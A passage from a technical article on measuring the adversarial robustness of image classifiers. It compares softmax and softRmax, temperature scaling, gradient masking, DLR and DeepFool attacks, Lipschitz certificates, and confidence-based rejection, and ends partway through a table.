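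Raina and colleagues report that high temperatures also improve adversarial training, but their comparison may mix two training procedures. For three of the four adversarial methods, the figures at temperature 1 are identical to those they give elsewhere for networks trained without rescaled gradients.

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained image classifiers at high temperatures and reported far larger gains. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, PGD reduced an ordinary ResNet50 to 0% accuracy but left one trained at temperature 100 with 94.29%, just below its 95.05% accuracy without an attack.

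Xuan and colleagues computed all the attack gradients at a temperature of 1, and argue that this avoids weakening them. But a network trained at temperature 100 has inflated logits, and a temperature of 1 leaves them inflated, which is the same condition that made distilled networks look robust. Robust accuracy also jumped from 0.56% at a training temperature of 10 to 91.09% at 30, which would be surprisingly sudden if the margins were growing steadily. A simple check would be to divide the logits by the training temperature during the attack, but they don't report doing this.

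Xuan and colleagues' other results also suggest that the PGD attack failed. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, reduced the accuracy of the network trained at temperature 100 to 37.32%, so PGD had overestimated its worst-case accuracy by at least 57 points. Even 37.32% may be far too high, because the Carlini-Wagner attack was weaker than PGD on the ordinary network, leaving it with 19.19% accuracy when PGD left it with none. They say that high-temperature training exploits a weakness of PGD and gives no robustness against targeted attacks.

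### Reversing the signal without moving the boundary

With two labels, a temperature can flatten the slope that an attack follows but can't reverse it the way softRmax can. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a reversed signal can affect an attack on a trained classifier.

One defence targets score-based attacks, which try changes to a picture and keep those that shrink the logit margin. It divides the margins into intervals, for example from 0 to 6, and reverses the order within each. True margins of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 appear to the attacker as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. As the picture approaches the boundary, the attacker sees the margin grow and rejects the change. The defence also adjusts the logits to keep the stated confidence accurate, and it changes almost no predictions.

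On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a classifier with this defence kept 80.59% accuracy after 2,500 queries by the Square attack, a score-based method that uses random search. The best earlier defence, adversarial training, kept 67.44%. Chen and colleagues state that their method does not improve worst-case robustness, as one would expect when the boundary barely moves.

Researchers are still developing defences of this type. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes one that adjusts a fixed classifier's probabilities to control the gradient signal they give an attacker. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) is meant to resist attackers who adapt to such defences.

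### The equivalent test for softRmax

SoftRmax allows the same kind of test. Since ‖z − e_i‖² = ‖z‖² + 1 − 2z_i, the nearest centre always belongs to the label with the largest logit. Softmax can therefore replace softRmax during an attack without changing any predicted label.

An attacker can take a network trained with softRmax, compute the attack's loss with softmax, and test the resulting pictures on the original network. In the earlier two-label example, this makes the previously failed attack on the input at u = −0.2 succeed, because FGSM now moves the input towards the boundary and flips its label.

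Wang and Loog always attacked a network through the function they had trained it with. Combining each network with each attack loss gives four cases:

| Function used in training | Attack uses softmax | Attack uses softRmax |
|---|---|---|
| softmax | A | B |
| softRmax | C | D |

Wang and Loog's FGSM and BIM experiments cover A and D, as do Ingendaa's. The full design is a proposal, and the values of B and C are unknown. Each row must use a single trained network, because retraining could change the boundary.

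On CIFAR-10 under BIM at ε = 0.1, Wang and Loog measured 10.39% for A and 44.25% for D. C would divide softRmax's lead of 33.86 points into two parts:

D − A = (D − C) + (C − A).

D − C is the drop in the softRmax network's accuracy when the attacker switches to softmax. C − A is the lead that remains when the attack uses softmax on both networks. The possible results for C have different meanings:

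- If C is about 10%, softRmax's entire lead comes from its effect on the attack.
- If C is about 44%, switching to softmax doesn't help the attacker, and the lead must have another cause. Larger margins are one candidate.
- If C is 25%, about 19 points of the lead come from softRmax's effect on the attack and about 15 points remain.
- If C is well above 44%, softmax is the worse guide for attacking this network. The result then says little about whether softRmax's own loss misdirects the attack, and D remains the better estimate of robustness.

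B tests whether the softRmax formula can make a network appear robust even though it was not trained with the formula. If B appears much more robust than A, the formula alone can mislead an attack. If the two are close, any misdirection in D probably depends on where softRmax training places the logits relative to the centres.

Ingendaa's DeepFool distances on CIFAR-10 suggest that C will stay above A. On MNIST, C could fall to A or below it, because the Boundary Attack fooled softRmax more easily than softmax in Ingendaa's measurements.

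### Choosing the scale for the swap

The swap also changes the scale of the confidence, which could distort the comparison. SoftRmax training pulls the logits towards a centre, such as (1, 0, …, 0). With ten labels, softmax at a temperature of 1 gives the correct label a probability of only 0.23 at that point, so the attack would spread across all nine wrong labels. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability is 0.9996, and the strongest wrong label has far more influence on the attack once the logits leave the centre.

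The tester should therefore attack both A and C at several temperatures and count a picture as robust only if every attack fails. Testing only the softRmax network this way would bias the comparison against it.

B needs a different adjustment, because a network trained with softmax can have logits far from every softRmax centre, where all the probabilities are close to 1/k. Dividing the logits by a constant brings them closer to the centres. The tester also has to choose a constant to add to all the logits, since this changes the softRmax probabilities but not the softmax ones. Neither the division nor the addition moves the boundary.

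### What the swap can't repair

Changing the output function affects only how the attack combines the gradients of the individual logits, so the attack can still fail if those gradients are misleading. Suppose that u, which measures progress from the correct centre to the wrong one, first falls and then rises as an input moves towards the boundary. The softmax loss does the same, so FGSM starts in the wrong direction under softmax too. A positive C − A therefore doesn't prove that the margins are larger.

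Cross-entropy with softmax can also be a poor loss for attacking a network that was trained with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues say that, with any such defence, they first suspect that standard softmax attacks are poorly suited to it. Their attack on the Max-Mahalanobis classifier supports this, since targeting the distances directly lowered accuracy far more than rescaling the logits did. A better attack might also remove most of softRmax's remaining accuracy in C.

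Searching over many scales has the same limit. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a test of several adversarially trained networks with the logits multiplied by 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the paper's own method kept higher accuracy at even the most damaging scale than under AutoAttack, a standard set of several different attacks. Hitaj and colleagues also say that their rescaled attack is not optimal because it adjusts only one number.

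## How can distance to the boundary be measured without confidence, and what does it show about adversarial training?

Swapping a classifier's output function shows how much an attack depended on confidence, but doesn't measure the distance to the boundary. Testers can bound that distance, called the input-space margin, from both sides. An attack that flips a label with a change of length 0.3 proves that the margin is at most 0.3. A certificate is a proof that no change shorter than a stated length can flip the label, so it bounds the margin from below.

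### Attack losses that use only the logits

An attacker can leave probabilities out of the loss altogether and maximise

max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y,

which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. Carlini and Wagner used a loss of this kind in their 2016 attacks. It is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong. If there is an adversarial example within the budget, the point of highest loss is therefore an adversarial example too. The softRmax loss offers no such guarantee when there are more than two labels. A constant temperature does little harm to this attack, because it changes only the gradient's length and PGD uses only the signs.

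A temperature that varies between inputs can still mislead it. If the network reports M(x)/T(x) instead of the logit margin M(x), the attack can shrink the reported margin by moving to where T is larger, without getting any closer to the boundary. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes that problem. It belongs to AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, give the formula as

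DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3),

where z_π1 is the largest logit and z_π3 the third largest. A temperature divides the numerator and the denominator by the same number, even if that number depends on the input, and a constant added to every logit cancels. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first label correct, the loss is −0.5. It is still −0.5 for logits of 20, 10 and 0.

DLR needs at least three labels. A targeted version replaces the largest wrong logit with the logit of a chosen label t and divides by z_π1 − ½(z_π3 + z_π4). The attacker runs it once for each of several targets, which takes longer but usually finds more adversarial examples.

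An attack can also raise the DLR loss without reducing the logit margin. In the example, lowering the third logit from 0 to −2 raises the loss from −0.5 to −0.25, but the margin stays at 1. Attacks using either loss follow the gradients of the network's logits, so they can fail where those gradients point away from the boundary, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

### Searching for the nearest boundary

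PGD with either loss only reports whether it found an adversarial example within a given budget. DeepFool instead looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, describe how it works. At the current point x, it replaces the network's outputs f with their linear approximations. For each wrong label l, the distance to the approximate boundary with the original label k is

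|f_l(x) − f_k(x)| / ‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_k(x)‖₂.

DeepFool picks the label whose approximate boundary is closest, steps straight to that boundary, and repeats the calculation from there until the classifier's predicted label changes. It estimates the margin as the length of all the steps added together.

In the earlier softRmax example with logits (1 − u, u), the input at u = −0.2 has a logit gap of 1.4 and a gradient difference of length 2. DeepFool divides the first by the second and gets the correct distance, 0.7, in one step. It does not use the softRmax loss, which sent FGSM in the wrong direction.

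This works only if f stands for the logits. Mickisch and colleagues describe a version that uses the class probabilities, which makes the measurement depend on confidence again. For the classifier σ(20x) at x = 1, the two probabilities differ by almost exactly 1 and their difference has a slope of about 0.00000008, so the first step would be about 12 million units long. With logits, the first step has length 1, which is the true distance to the boundary.

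Flat logits cause a similar error. For the network with u = σ(100(x − 0.9)) at x = 1, DeepFool's first step is about 110 units long, the same wrong distance that the magnitude-margin ratio gave. That step flips the label, so DeepFool stops and returns about 110. A binary search back along the same line takes little compute and would find the boundary 0.1 away from x = 1.

The Boundary Attack moves along the boundary using only labels. At each step it makes a random move that keeps the distance from the original picture roughly constant, then moves slightly closer to the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The cautious probabilities of a classifier like softRmax cannot lead the attack into the tail, because it doesn't use them and it gradually moves back towards the original.

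The attack is slow, and stopping it early overestimates the distance to the boundary. It can also settle on a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest. Ingendaa found it too slow to give useful results on CIFAR. Newer decision-based attacks such as HopSkipJump and GeoDA query many points around one place on the boundary and use the labels to estimate which direction is perpendicular to it. They need fewer queries, but they rely on the boundary being nearly flat.

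### Lower bounds from certificates

A certificate needs a limit on how fast the logit margin can change. Suppose a change of length d can alter the logit margin by at most L·d, wherever it starts. L is then a Lipschitz constant of the logit margin. Flipping the label means bringing the logit margin down from M to zero, which takes a change of length at least

M / L.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Tsuzuku and colleagues. Temperature also cancels here, because it divides M and L by the same factor. The classifiers σ(x) and σ(20x) have L = 1 and L = 20, and at x = 1 both get a certificate of 1, which is their exact distance to the boundary.

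The formula resembles the inverse of Wang and Loog's magnitude-margin ratio, but their ratio uses the slope at the picture, while a certificate uses the steepest slope anywhere. For the network with u = σ(100(x − 0.9)), the logit margin at x = 1 is almost 1 and its steepest slope is 50, so the certificate is 0.02. The true distance of 0.1 lies between the certificate and DeepFool's estimate of 110.

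Certificates for deep networks are usually much weaker. One valid L is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. For twenty layers that can each double a change, this product is over a million, even if no actual change grows that much. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call the numerical bounds on standard pretrained networks vacuous, and say that networks built to have a small L lose accuracy on ordinary inputs.

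Other certificates have different drawbacks. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of a picture, and its guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network. Exact verification works on the original network, but *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) puts its practical limit at about 100,000 activations. Most evidence about the margins of large networks therefore consists of upper bounds from attacks. These bounds can prove that a margin is small but not that it is large, because a better attack might find a closer adversarial example.

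### A network that resists cross-entropy but not DLR

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large disagreement between attacks on the same network. Its method, ConjMask, fine-tunes an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. It selects pictures that the network gets wrong or labels with a confidence below 0.2. For each one, it rescales the pixel values and the loss gradients, multiplies them pixel by pixel, and blends random noise into the pixels where the product is largest in magnitude. The network trains on these altered pictures but receives ordinary ones at test time.

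The table gives robust accuracy in percent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. LogitReg is an addition to ConjMask that mainly penalises a wide spread of logits.

| Network | Training | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 91.52 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-18 | ConjMask | 85.27 | 77.55 | 77.02 | 1.28 |
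| ResNet-18 | ConjMask and LogitReg | 87.64 | 62.71 | 36.92 | 43.29 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 74.57 | 44.14 | 43.92 | 42.27 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ConjMask | 83.91 | 69.10 | 68.28 | 0.20 |
| ViT-Tiny | ConjMask | 71.49 | 39.19 | 29.49 | 13.96 |
| ViT-Tiny | TRADES | 71.95 | 32.95 | 32.46 | 35.51 |

Under a cross-entropy attack, the ResNet-18 trained with ConjMask has 77% robust accuracy and looks far more robust than the one adversarially trained with TRADES. Under a DLR attack, its robust accuracy is only 1.28%. Both attacks had the same budget and the model's decision boundary was the same, so adversarial examples exist within 8/255 of nearly every picture. The cross-entropy attack's failure to find them accounts for at least 75.7 of the 77 points.

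Zhang, Lou and colleagues don't present ConjMask as a complete defence. They say that it mainly affects cross-entropy gradients and that the deployed model has no gradient-obfuscation mechanism. The failure of the cross-entropy attack is still gradient masking in Athalye and colleagues' broad sense, even though the model adds no random noise or preprocessing at test time. Rescaling the logits before the attack would help to show whether excessive confidence causes the failure.

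With LogitReg added, the results are less extreme but still inconclusive. Accuracy is 62.71% under PGD and 36.92% under APGD with the same cross-entropy loss, so a better search alone lowers it by about 26 points. Accuracy under the DLR loss is 43.29%, but the images that survive that attack may not be the ones that survive cross-entropy, so worst-case accuracy is at most 36.92% and could be much lower.

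The TRADES results on ResNet-18 differ by less than two points across the three attacks. On ViT-Tiny, cross-entropy is slightly more effective than DLR against the TRADES network, so a tester can't simply replace one loss with the other.

### How far adversarial training moves the boundary

If adversarial training succeeds, and the attack that supplied its examples was a strong one, the boundary should end up further from the data.

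Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool throughout training to measure the distance to the decision boundary from 1,000 random training pictures and 1,000 random test pictures. In ordinary training, the average distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then declined, even while the test error was still falling.

They then replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance still fell slightly during 40 passes but stayed higher than in ordinary training. On MNIST, it rose slightly, and the ℓ2 distance was nearly twice that of the ordinarily trained network. The PGD perturbations were limited in the ℓ∞ norm, so the gain extended to ℓ2.

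DeepFool's dependence on confidence is unlikely to explain these results. When DeepFool works with probabilities, it tends to overestimate the margins of confident networks most. Ordinary networks grow more confident during training, so this error would increase their measured distances, but those distances fell. The error would also inflate the distances of ordinary networks more than those of adversarially trained ones, which are less confident.

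Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured distance to the boundary in more detail for two ResNet-50 networks, one of them adversarially trained with a budget of 0.5. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, ten from each class, that both networks classified correctly. For each picture they searched for the shortest change that flips the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions.

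The reported results are accuracies at several distances. Dividing each one by the network's accuracy without an attack gives the share of its correctly classified pictures whose nearest known boundary lies beyond that distance.

| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

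The typical distance is therefore a little over 0.1 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. For MNIST, where Paiton and colleagues used 500 pictures, the same calculation shows that the nearest known boundary is more than 2 away for about 2% of pictures with ordinary training and 70% with adversarial training.

The ordinary network's boundary is also close in many directions. Even in the tenth direction, 89 of the 100 CIFAR-10 pictures have a boundary within a distance of 0.25. With adversarial training, only 19 have one within 1 in that direction.

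Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature, or how sharply it bends, for 50 of the pictures. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test pictures. DeepFool and other measurement methods that treat the boundary as flat should therefore be more accurate on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

These distances are upper bounds, and the search that produced them included cross-entropy in its objective. This hardly matters for the ordinary network, because a better search could only lower its measured distance. But a better search could also lower the adversarially trained network's distance, which could reduce the measured gap between the two.

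Different attacks give similar enough results on adversarially trained networks that a large error is unlikely. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked one such CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 70.28% under APGD with cross-entropy, 68.23% with DLR and 67.29% with targeted DLR. Changing the loss therefore lowered this network's accuracy by three points, compared with 76 for the ResNet-18 trained with ConjMask. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 44.06%, 39.59% and 38.81%.

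An attack that starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR, with a few extra steps in between, achieved most of the targeted attack's benefit in about a seventh of the time, leaving 67.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy was less effective, leaving 69.55%.

Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the margins of 10,000 test pictures with FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. They compared the share of pictures that were both correctly classified and had margins above 8/255 with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

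### What attacks that see only labels find

All of those attacks use gradients. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) also ran decision-based attacks in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with an adversarially trained version.

On 1,000 correctly classified pictures, DeepFool needed an ℓ2 change of 0.209 for the ordinary network and 3.618 for the adversarially trained one. Rahmati and colleagues call the ratio of the second to the first the robustness gain, which here is about 17. DeepFool also took fewer steps on the adversarially trained network, with a median of two instead of four, as one would expect if that network's boundary is flatter.

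On 300 pictures, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA also needed larger changes to fool the adversarially trained network. Low confidence can't have caused this. But in the equivalent test on MNIST, the Boundary Attack fooled SoftRmax more easily than softmax.

The robustness gain was smaller under the decision-based attacks than under DeepFool, and it grew as the attacks made more queries. Rahmati and colleagues attribute this to the flatter boundary, which makes the direction perpendicular to it easier to estimate from labels. Results from GeoDA, the attack that relies most explicitly on flatness, support this explanation. GeoDA did about as well as HopSkipJump on the ordinary network but found much smaller changes than HopSkipJump did on the adversarially trained one.

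Part of the difference may arise because the gain is a ratio. Suppose the true margins are 0.2 and 3.4, a gain of 17. If an attack with few queries overshoots by 3 in both cases, the measured margins are 3.2 and 6.4, and the gain appears to be 2. More queries would reduce the overshoot and raise the measured gain, which is the pattern Rahmati and colleagues observed. A smaller gain under a weak attack is therefore poor evidence that the boundary is closer than DeepFool's estimate. A decision-based attack that found shorter changes than DeepFool on the adversarially trained network itself would be stronger evidence.

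### Why the logit margin falls as the distance grows

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the data, but it also makes networks less confident. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training lowered the largest logit in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and narrowed the gap between the two largest logits. On CIFAR-10, the most common gap after adversarial training was close to zero, and few gaps exceeded five.

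Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, found that the effect grows with the budget used in training. As they raised the budget, the logit margins of the test pictures clustered closer to zero. They describe this as pictures concentrating around the decision boundary, but they are referring to logit margins and use a separate term for distance in the input space. Their result therefore need not contradict what Paiton and colleagues found.

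In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident, giving lower probabilities to their wrong answers. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the paper reports an average calibration error of 0.19 for these networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The 0.67 figure is hard to interpret, because a network that is confident and usually right should have a small calibration error.

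A short calculation shows how the two margins can move in opposite directions. Draw a straight line from a picture to the nearest point on the boundary. Along this line, of length d, the logit margin drops from M to zero, so its average slope is s = M/d. The distance is therefore

d = M / s.

If training halves the logit margin and cuts the slope to a tenth, the distance to the boundary grows fivefold. In Rahmati and colleagues' experiment, the measured distance grew about 17-fold. If the logit margins also shrank to a fifth, the average slope must have become about 87 times smaller.

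Wen and colleagues' results suggest how the slope falls. They examined the singular values of each layer's weights, which measure how much the layer stretches its input in different directions. With stronger adversarial training, these values varied less in most layers. They conclude that the network responds more smoothly to changes in every direction, which prevents sudden jumps in the logits but also draws the logits of different pictures closer together.

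The training loss pushes ordinary networks towards ever larger logits, but it discourages confidence during adversarial training. An adversarially trained network usually still gets some of the attacked pictures wrong, and scaling up the logits increases the loss on those pictures. Suppose a two-label network gets 70% of the attacked pictures right and has the same confidence in every answer. Its average cross-entropy is lowest when that confidence is 70%, which corresponds to a logit gap of only 0.85.

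### Does the lower confidence contribute to the robustness?

Seguin and colleagues trained a student network to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained teacher, using only unaltered pictures. The student reached 30.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.5% for the teacher. They counted a picture as robust only if the network still classified it correctly under APGD with cross-entropy and then with DLR.

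In a second version, the student's targets kept the adversarially trained teacher's logit values but assigned them to labels according to an ordinary network's ranking. The targets therefore still had low logits and narrow gaps. This student classified 87.86% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

Low logits are therefore not enough to pass the teacher's robustness on to the student. In another variant, Seguin and colleagues kept the teacher's largest logit in place and shuffled the rest, and the student reached 13.3% robust accuracy. When they also corrected the teacher's mistakes on the training images, that fell to 0.1%. Most of the student's robustness in the first case had come from the teacher's wrong answers, which contain information about which classes resemble one another.

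Grabinski and colleagues' comparison also suggests that low confidence alone doesn't make a network robust. Four of its networks use two unusual designs, one that normalises the network's features and weights and one that combines several networks. Both designs gave much lower confidence than the others, with or without adversarial training, but the two networks without adversarial training still count as non-robust.

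Neither result rules out a small contribution from confidence in other networks. The attack results suggest how small it might be in adversarially trained ones. On the CIFAR-10 network that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested, attacking with DLR, which ignores the overall scale of the logits, lowered accuracy by only two points more than attacking with cross-entropy.

### When logit margin and distance rise together

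The relationship is different within a single network. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins rank pictures in the same order as their input-space margins. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack budget, some threshold on the logit margin separates the robust pictures from the vulnerable ones.

Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between logit margin and distance to the boundary reached 0.86 and was at least 0.68 in 30 of the networks. At 0.86, the picture with the larger logit margin is also further from the boundary in about 93% of pairs.

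This is compatible with the fall in logit margins because the slope s can be similar across pictures within one network but very different between networks. In the following invented example, the slope is 50 for the ordinary network and 1 for the adversarially trained one.

| Picture | Ordinary: logit margin | Ordinary: distance | Adversarially trained: logit margin | Adversarially trained: distance |
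|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 15 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

Within each network, the rankings by logit margin and by distance agree perfectly, but the network with the larger logit margins has the smaller distances. A tester can therefore use logit margins to find the most vulnerable pictures in a margin-consistent network, but not to decide which of two networks is more robust.

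Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the network's layers roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. A limit on how fast the logits can change does not guarantee margin consistency. If the logit margin can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, a picture at distance 1 from the boundary may have a logit margin of 0.9 while one at distance 2 has only 0.5.

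The two exceptions had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. Both networks were trained with methods designed to enlarge the input-space margin directly, and one used the MMA training of Ding and colleagues. The other had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 networks tested on CIFAR-10, at 63.89%. So a classifier can be among the most robust even if its logit margins poorly predict its distances to the boundary.

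When logit margin and distance to the boundary are highly correlated, it is hard to tell which one explains why some pictures survive an attack. Suppose a tester finds that attacks succeed mostly on the pictures with the smallest logit margins. High confidence could be protecting the others, but the same pattern would appear if only distance mattered, because the pictures with small logit margins are mostly the ones closest to the boundary. Collecting more pictures from the same network wouldn't help, since the two quantities would still be correlated.

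An experiment can separate the effects of distance and confidence by changing only confidence. Giving each picture its own temperature can put the logit margins in any order without moving the boundary. If the same pictures still survive the attack, their distance from the boundary is the more likely explanation. If different pictures survive, confidence was affecting the attack. A decision-based attack on the unaltered network gives a second check, because it uses only the predicted labels.

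For softRmax, even the correlation within a network is doubtful. Ngnawé and colleagues tested only networks trained to be robust, and they warn that margin consistency may disappear if training maps all the pictures of a class to nearly the same point, because this would erase the small differences that encode distance. The softRmax loss rewards this mapping, so two pictures could both have logit margins close to 1 even if one is ten times further from the boundary.

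## When does low confidence give real protection?

A classifier's confidence affects the outcome only if a person or a program acts on it. Otherwise, a wrong label does the same harm at a confidence of 0.3 as at 0.99. The usual way to act on confidence is rejection, which means discarding the label when confidence is below a threshold τ. A diagnostic program could then request further tests, and a self-driving car could slow to a stop. Rejection protects the system if attackers can't get wrong labels past the threshold and most ordinary inputs still pass it.

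### Measuring robustness with rejection

When the system rejects inputs whose confidence is below τ, an attacker needs a change within the budget that produces a wrong label with confidence of at least τ. Robust error with rejection is the share of test pictures for which such a change exists. Running an attack gives only a lower bound on this error.

*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) calls this measure "adversarial error". It also reports natural error, because a classifier could bring adversarial error to zero by rejecting every input. Natural error counts a clean picture as an error if the classifier mislabels or rejects it.

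In this invented example, classifiers A and B both label all 100 clean pictures correctly, and the attack flips every label.

| Threshold τ | A: clean pictures accepted | A: wrong labels accepted | B: clean pictures accepted | B: wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 98 | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 35 | 99 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 98 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 2 | 90 | 12 |

B is twice as safe as A when both accept 98 clean pictures, and nearly three times as safe when both accept 90. At τ = 0.9, B accepts 30 wrong labels and rejects only two clean pictures. A accepts only 10 wrong labels at this threshold, but it also rejects 40 clean pictures. For A to accept 98 clean pictures, its threshold has to fall to 0.6, where it accepts 60 wrong labels.

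A shared threshold can also make a classifier look better because of its temperature alone. With two labels, raising the temperature lowers every confidence but doesn't change how the pictures rank by confidence. Fewer wrong labels then pass τ = 0.9, but a lower threshold would accept exactly the same pictures as before. Testers should therefore set τ separately for each classifier, so that they all accept the same share of the clean pictures they label correctly, such as 99%.

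### SoftRmax's confidence in its wrong answers

In Wang and Loog's MNIST test at ε = 100, the softRmax network's confidence in its wrong labels stayed near chance, while the softmax network's was 1. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would have rejected the softRmax network's errors but accepted the softmax network's.

However, FGSM is designed to raise the loss, not to produce confident errors, and softRmax's loss is already high in the tail. Even a budget of 1 covers the full pixel range from 0 to 1, so an attacker could replace a 3 with an ordinary picture of a 7, which any useful classifier would accept as a 7. The near-chance confidence at ε = 100 therefore results from the direction of FGSM's step and can't be a worst-case result.

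The earlier line with logits (1 − u, u) shows what happens at smaller budgets. Label 1 is correct, the input is at u = −0.2, and the boundary is at 0.5. A fair comparison sets each threshold so that the classifier just accepts the clean input.

| | softRmax | softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold τ | 0.973 | 0.802 |
| Where the classifier accepts label 2 | u from 0.857 to 1.2 | u of 1.2 or more |
| Distance to the nearest accepted error | 1.06 | 1.40 |

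Without rejection, an attack succeeds with a move of 0.7 under either function. Rejection makes the attacker move further under both, but softmax gives more protection than softRmax here. SoftRmax does better only against an attack that overshoots, because its confidence falls again beyond u = 1.2, while softmax's keeps rising. An attacker who wants a confident error can aim for the wrong label's centre, where softRmax's confidence is 1.

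Wang and Loog suggest studying softRmax for detecting inputs unlike the training data. To find out whether rejecting its low-confidence predictions protects against attack, a tester would have to minimise the distance from inputs to each wrong class centre and count how many of the resulting errors pass the confidence threshold.

### Training for low confidence under attack

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, developed a method that trains a network to be unsure about adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial training asks for a probability of 1 on the correct label however much the attack has changed the picture. Their method lowers the target as the change δ grows:

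target = λ · (all probability on the correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/k on every label),

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.

A clean picture has λ = 1, so its target is the usual one. At the full budget, λ is zero and the target gives every label equal probability. The transition is steep when ρ = 10. With ten labels, the target probability of the correct label drops to about 0.41 at a tenth of the budget and to almost exactly 0.1 at half of it.

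The attack has to change as well. An attack on cross-entropy could stop where all the labels are equally likely, because the loss there is high, but the system would reject that picture. Stutz and colleagues instead maximise the largest probability of any wrong label,

max_{j≠y} p_j(x + δ),

both to create training examples and to test the finished network. This is the attack that Wang and Loog's experiment lacks.

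They hoped the network would stay unsure on changes beyond those it had trained on, including larger changes and those limited in other norms. To test this, they set each network's confidence threshold to accept 99% of the correctly classified clean pictures and took the worst result from several attacks. They calculated the error only over pictures for which the classifier accepted at least one version within the budget.

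On CIFAR-10, against the attacks that both networks had trained for (ε = 0.03), the new method's robust error with rejection was about 68%, slightly worse than the figure of about 63% for ordinary adversarial training. Against ℓ2 attacks, which neither had trained for, its error was about 52%, compared with 98%. On MNIST, increasing the ℓ∞ budget from the training value of 0.3 to 0.4 completely defeated ordinary adversarial training, but the new method's error was about 12%.

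These gains are better evidence of real protection than softRmax's near-chance confidence, because the attacks were designed to cause confident errors and every network had the same chance to reject inputs. However, the measured errors are only lower bounds.

### Rejecting inputs near the boundary

A system can also reject inputs without using confidence. Laidlaw and Feizi start from an adversarially trained classifier and reject any input within a distance γ of its decision boundary. They expect most clean images to lie farther than γ from the boundary and most adversarial examples to lie just across it.

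Let F(r) be the share of clean pictures that the original classifier either gets wrong or gets right with a margin below r. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that, for an attack budget ε,

natural error = F(γ), and adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ).

The first equation follows from the rule, which rejects every correctly classified picture with a margin below γ. The second holds because an attacker must move a picture with margin m a distance m to reach the boundary, and then at least γ further to avoid rejection. With a budget of ε, the attacker can do this only if m is at most ε − γ.

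The exact distance is usually infeasible to compute, so the system attacks each picture with budget γ and rejects it if the label changes. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for ε = 8/255, in percent.

| Rejection distance γ | Clean, correct | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
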